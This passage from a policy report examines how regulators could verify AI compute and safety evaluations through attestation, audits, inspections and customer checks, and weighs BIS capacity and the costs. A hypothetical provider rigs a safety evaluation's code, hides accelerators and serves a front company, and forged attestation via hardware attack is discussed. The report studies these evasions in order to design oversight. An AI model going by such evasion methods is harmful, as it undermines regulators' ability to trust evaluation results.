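The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) was a call for information on how to protect advanced models from theft and tampering, open for a month from 29 January. The science department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre defined attestation broadly, as evidence that a system is running approved configurations at every level from the hardware to the model weights. They asked how ready each technology was, how much it would slow the machines, whether operators could retrofit it, and what evidence would give people confidence in it. The call proposed no rule for providers, but one of its research areas was how to verify that a system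 runs exactly the approved weights, which the regulator in the running example also needs to know.

Two of the responses, both dated 27 February, recommend almost entirely different measures. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body whose members include the main chip vendors, dismissed contracts and provider certifications as "governance assurances not cryptographic guarantees". It recommended trusted execution environments with remote attestation. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) never mentions attestation. The company, which organises outside researchers to find security flaws, recommended tests in which experts attack AI systems, channels for reporting flaws, cash rewards, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

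Each respondent recommended roughly what it or its members sell. Both may be right, because the methods address different risks. Outside experts can find a weakness in a model's safeguards that no signed report would reveal, while attestation can prove which model the experts attacked. But a regulator that received an expert's findings from one provider and a signed report from another could not tell which provider had the better evidence. The two letters are consistent with the premise but support it only weakly, especially as neither came from a compute provider.

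Customer demand might lead providers to buy good attestation without a regulator. The consortium expects this demand to come from organisations that have valuable models or sensitive data and want more than a contractual promise. But those customers want protection from the provider, whereas a developer that rents machines for a safety evaluation may be as happy with an inflated score as the provider is. A provider that trains its own models has no outside customer to satisfy.

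A better objection is that evidence needs only a common format to be comparable, so the regulator could specify the claims and the form of the verifier's result and leave the hardware open. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for something close to this in its submission, which calls for research on making attestation reports interoperable across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. This is a good argument against a closed list of products, but assurance levels would still be needed, because a weak scheme and a strong one can produce results in the same format. The industry appears to agree that levels are needed. The consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* reports that the group also urged the US government to define them for "Confidential AI".

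### Whether a regulator can choose well

BIS is a useful test of the third premise because it already regulates AI chips and would administer the Chip Security Act. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, gives BIS's staffing and workload.

| BIS | Fiscal year 2013 | Latest year in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Funded positions, whole bureau | 403 | 585 (2024) |
| Positions in the licensing and rule-making arm | 217 | 218 (2024) |
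| Positions in the enforcement arm | 171 | 247 (2024) |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) |

The part of BIS that writes technical rules gained one position in eleven years, while licence applications rose by half. Over half of the bureau's new positions went to a separate office for communications supply chains. The auditors also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. It had last made one in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017.

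The bureau's headcount fell by 101, or 19%, between 2024 and April 2026, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics. At least 15 licensing officers left, as did the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. According to chip companies' data, the average wait for certain licences to allied countries was 76 days in the first half of 2025, about double the bureau's overall average two years earlier. More staff might not have eliminated all the delays. Several people told Bloomberg that the bureau's head insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence, though another person familiar with its operations denied that closer political control had caused the backlog.

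The withdrawal clause drafted earlier gives a regulator 14 days to judge a newly discovered flaw. A bureau in this condition would probably miss that deadline, and providers would keep submitting reports that anyone with the right equipment could forge.

The administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, compared with $235 million the year before, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Kessler told Congress that enforcement was "spread too thin" and asked to expand it from 299 positions to 669. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would give the bureau $414.2 million, but the bill is not law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), proposed on 8 December, would extend temporary funding to 19 March 2027 and does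 not include a full-year budget for the Commerce Department. ITI (2025), a technology industry association, argued that Congress should ensure BIS can enforce existing controls before making sweeping changes.

ITI's point is reasonable for export controls, but a compute regulator would have a smaller job. Suppose five vendors each release firmware every month and each release takes two engineers a week to assess. The work would take 120 engineer-weeks a year, or fewer than three full-time engineers. Investigating flaws, supervising laboratories and hearing applications might bring the team to 20. BIS's request for $11.7 million to fund 38 engineers and technical experts works out to about $308,000 each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) had requested 19 at a similar rate. At that rate, a team of 20 would cost about $6.2 million a year,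 less than two days' rent on the 64,000 accelerators in the earlier example of a flaw in most of the fleet.

Hiring and keeping the right 20 people is harder than paying for them, because chip companies want the same engineers. One bill before Congress would let BIS recruit up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules for five years, at the pay of senior federal employees, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A small team is also vulnerable to departures. If four of the 20 leave, the regulator may lose the only person who understands one vendor's start-up code. Reorganisations can do similar damage. The British science department that helped run the 2026 call no longer exists, and its work has passed to two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page.

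A small team will depend on outsiders for advice, and the vendors know the most. BIS takes advice from technical committees with many members from industry. The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would also require the Commerce Department to consult private companies and analyse the cost of each mechanism. Vendors' advice may be accurate but omit things that matter to a regulator, such as the physical attacks that vendors consider out of scope. Companies that hope to sell verification have their own bias. For example, GeoComply, which checks users' locations for streaming and betting services, signed a letter supporting the Act, according to NBC News.

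A regulator can get independent advice from outside researchers and from standards bodies such as NIST. Outside researchers, many of them at universities, found most of the recent flaws in trusted execution environments, so HackerOne's proposals for rewards and legal protection would suit a compute regulator well. It could pay researchers for working attacks on recognised hardware and make vendors agree not to sue them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that NIST review the feasibility of any chip-level control before Congress mandates it. NIST has begun related work. The agenda for a workshop it held (NIST, 2026) includes data centre security standards from the research organisation RAND and the SL5 Task Force, as well as talks by Amazon and HPE staff. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) studies threats and gaps and makes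 basic recommendations, but does not include tests that a laboratory could apply to an accelerator.

Some advocates want the state to build the expertise itself. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that Britain, having set up its AI Security Institute, should now invest in verification technology, partly to gain diplomatic leverage.

Even a well-advised regulator will sometimes choose badly, and if it mandates a single scheme, the mistake will affect every provider at once. Recognising two or more schemes only partly reduces that risk, since one attack can defeat several vendors' hardware. The third premise seems plausible for a regulator with a narrow task, protected funding and a laboratory it trusts, but BIS's record gives little reason to assume that a legislature will provide these conditions.

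### Costs and who bears them

Lost performance is the best-measured cost. The table applies the lowest and highest losses measured on B300 servers, NVIDIA's 1% and Yin and Wang's 27%, to a hypothetical provider that rents out 10,000 accelerators around the clock at $3 an hour each, for annual revenue of about $263 million.

| Accelerators in confidential mode | Annual loss at 1% | Annual loss at 27% |
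|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $2.6 million | $71 million |
| 100 reserved for evaluations | $26,000 | $710,000 |

The scope of the rule therefore matters more than the disagreement between the two tests. Both measured finished models in use, so neither shows what attested training costs.

Other costs depend on whether the rule uses features that chips already have. For location checks, CSIS estimates that a firmware update would cost under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A new hardware feature requires a new chip design. According to the same analysis, a leading accelerator costs more than $500 million to design, and major changes usually take two to three years.

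CBO (2026) assessed the costs that the Chip Security Act would impose on private companies, but its assessment leaves out the expense of building and running the mechanisms. Conditions on an export licence do not count as mandates under the law that governs such estimates, so the assessment covers only requests for information from companies that need no licence. CBO expected those companies to have the information already and the cost to stay below a statutory limit.

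Revealing trade secrets also harms providers. Bernabei and colleagues suggest collecting only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and leaving out the training data. A verifier would follow that advice if it reported a yes or no instead of the raw evidence.

Fixed costs are harder on small providers. If compliance costs *K* dollars a year whatever the provider's size, and the provider rents out *N* accelerators at *r* dollars an hour, the cost as a share of revenue is

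*K* / (8,760 *rN*),

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose *K* is $500,000, for a compliance officer, laboratory fees and registry work. At $3 an hour, that is 3.7% of revenue for a provider with 512 accelerators and 0.02% for one with 100,000. The $500,000 is a guess, because no state has yet run a rule of this kind. The regulator can reduce the burden by collecting evidence from manufacturers once for all buyers, as in the earlier supply chain clause, and by letting small providers send their customers' regulated evaluations to a larger one. The second remedy would also hand the larger provider some of their business.

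Dominant chip vendors may gain more from fixed specifications than large providers do. A regulator with few engineers will study NVIDIA's scheme first, which will give providers another reason to buy from NVIDIA. Delay could hurt a rival more than testing fees, which are trivial compared with the cost of designing a chip. If validation took as long as it does under FIPS 140, the wait could outlast the chip's commercial life. Provisional recognition and a firm deadline would therefore help competition more than lower fees.

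Governments that want new chip companies have a particular interest in avoiding specifications that only established vendors can meet. The UK government published its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) in June. A minister told the House of Lords that the plan was worth £1.1 billion and included up to £400 million for buying new types of chip, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. If Britain also required evidence that only an established vendor's accelerators could produce, it would be paying for chips that its own providers could not use for regulated work. It could avoid this by requiring attestation features in its purchase contracts, so that the government, as a start-up's first large customer, would pay for them.

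### Work that moves elsewhere

A provider can also respond to a strict rule by moving work to older accelerators, to chips outside the legal definition, or to another country. Training is the easiest work to move because no user is waiting for an immediate response.

CSIS warns that buyers may turn away from American chips with built-in enforcement features and toward suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel. It compares this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering F-35 purchases, partly because of American control through embedded software. The comparison applies better to a state that fears foreign control of its equipment than to a provider whose own regulator asks for a signed report. Also, none of the four supplier countries makes an accelerator that rivals NVIDIA's at scale.

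How much work moves abroad will depend on where the legal duty falls. If the law applies to data centres, a developer can escape it by renting machines across the border. If it applies to anyone who offers a powerful model to the country's users, the developer needs acceptable evidence wherever the evaluation ran, and so has little reason to move it. This second kind of duty does not cover a model that is trained abroad and never offered for sale, and developers may prefer to leave a small country's market rather than comply.

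Displacement reduces the gain from a rule but not the cost of administering it. Suppose the rule costs *C* a year, a dangerous model released on a false score would do harm worth *L*, and the rule lowers the annual chance of such a release by *d* for work that stays within reach. If a share *s* of the risky work leaves, the rule is worth having when

(1 − *s*)*dL* > *C*.

If *C* is $50 million, *L* is $10 billion and a fifth of the work leaves, the rule has to lower the annual chance by at least 1 in 160. If four-fifths of the work leaves, the minimum reduction rises to 1 in 40. A narrow rule on release evaluations that cost $1 million would need a reduction of only 1 in 8,000 if a fifth of the work left. All these inputs are invented, and nobody can estimate *d* or *L* with much confidence. The fourth premise is therefore easy to defend for a narrow rule, but for a broad one it depends mostly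 on how dangerous the reader thinks advanced models are.

### Five arrangements tested on one provider

A hypothetical provider declares 20,000 accelerators to the regulator, rents out most of them and trains its own models on the rest. It deceives the regulator in three ways. It has another 600 undeclared accelerators in the same buildings that were bought through an affiliate. One of its customers is a front for a company that the law bars from renting advanced chips. It also changed the code of a required safety evaluation to improve its own model's score.

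| Arrangement | Number of accelerators | Customer's identity | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting with audits | Fair, if the auditor can see affiliates' accounts | Weak | Weak |
| Inspection | Good inside known buildings | None | Weak, unless an inspector watches the test |
| Customer identity checks | None | Fair, if the provider is honest | None |
| Voluntary certification | Depends on who joins | Depends on who joins | Good for those who join |
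| Mandatory specification | A minimum only | None | Good, unless someone attacks the hardware |

An auditor would look for the 600 accelerators in invoices and electricity bills. The accelerators add about 3% to the power used, which the provider could explain as extra cooling. The affiliate's accounts would show them, so the law should let the auditor see those accounts.

An inspector could find undeclared accelerators more directly by testing 100 accelerators at random positions in the buildings and comparing their device keys with the declared list. The chance of finding an undeclared one is about 95%. This method would miss any accelerators in a third, undeclared building. Inspectors are also scarce. BIS made about one check for every 25 licence applications it processed in 2023, and had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas when Kessler testified.

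Customer checks are the only arrangement aimed at front companies. CSIS argues that export enforcement should shift towards such checks in the cloud. In June, FDD Action (2026) published a coalition letter asking Congress for both customer checks and mandatory location verification. Asking for both makes sense because location checks would not expose a front company. But providers carry out the customer checks, and they may prefer not to look closely at customers that pay well.

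Under voluntary certification, providers that submit strong evidence face lighter supervision. CSIS favours a version of this for exports, with simpler conditions for buyers that let others verify how they use the chips. The invented provider could stay out, or certify only the cluster where everything is in order. The scheme still helps if the regulator spends the time it saves on inspecting providers that stay out. Suppose it has 40 inspection days a year for ten providers, or four each. If seven join and need one day each, the other three get 11 days each. Staying out then becomes riskier for a provider with something to hide, though an honest firm with old hardware would face the same scrutiny.

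A mandatory specification would expose the changed code, so the provider would have to forge the report instead, which takes a physical attack or an unpatched flaw. The specification would miss the other two deceptions, because the 600 accelerators would send no reports and the front company's work would run on genuine, correctly attested machines.

The regulator could therefore use audits and random inspections for the count, require customer checks with penalties for wilful blindness, and mandate a specification only for the evaluation. The provider might need to reserve only 100 accelerators to meet that specification. It could certify the rest of its fleet voluntarily in exchange for fewer inspections, and the regulator would learn what attestation costs at scale before deciding whether to require more.
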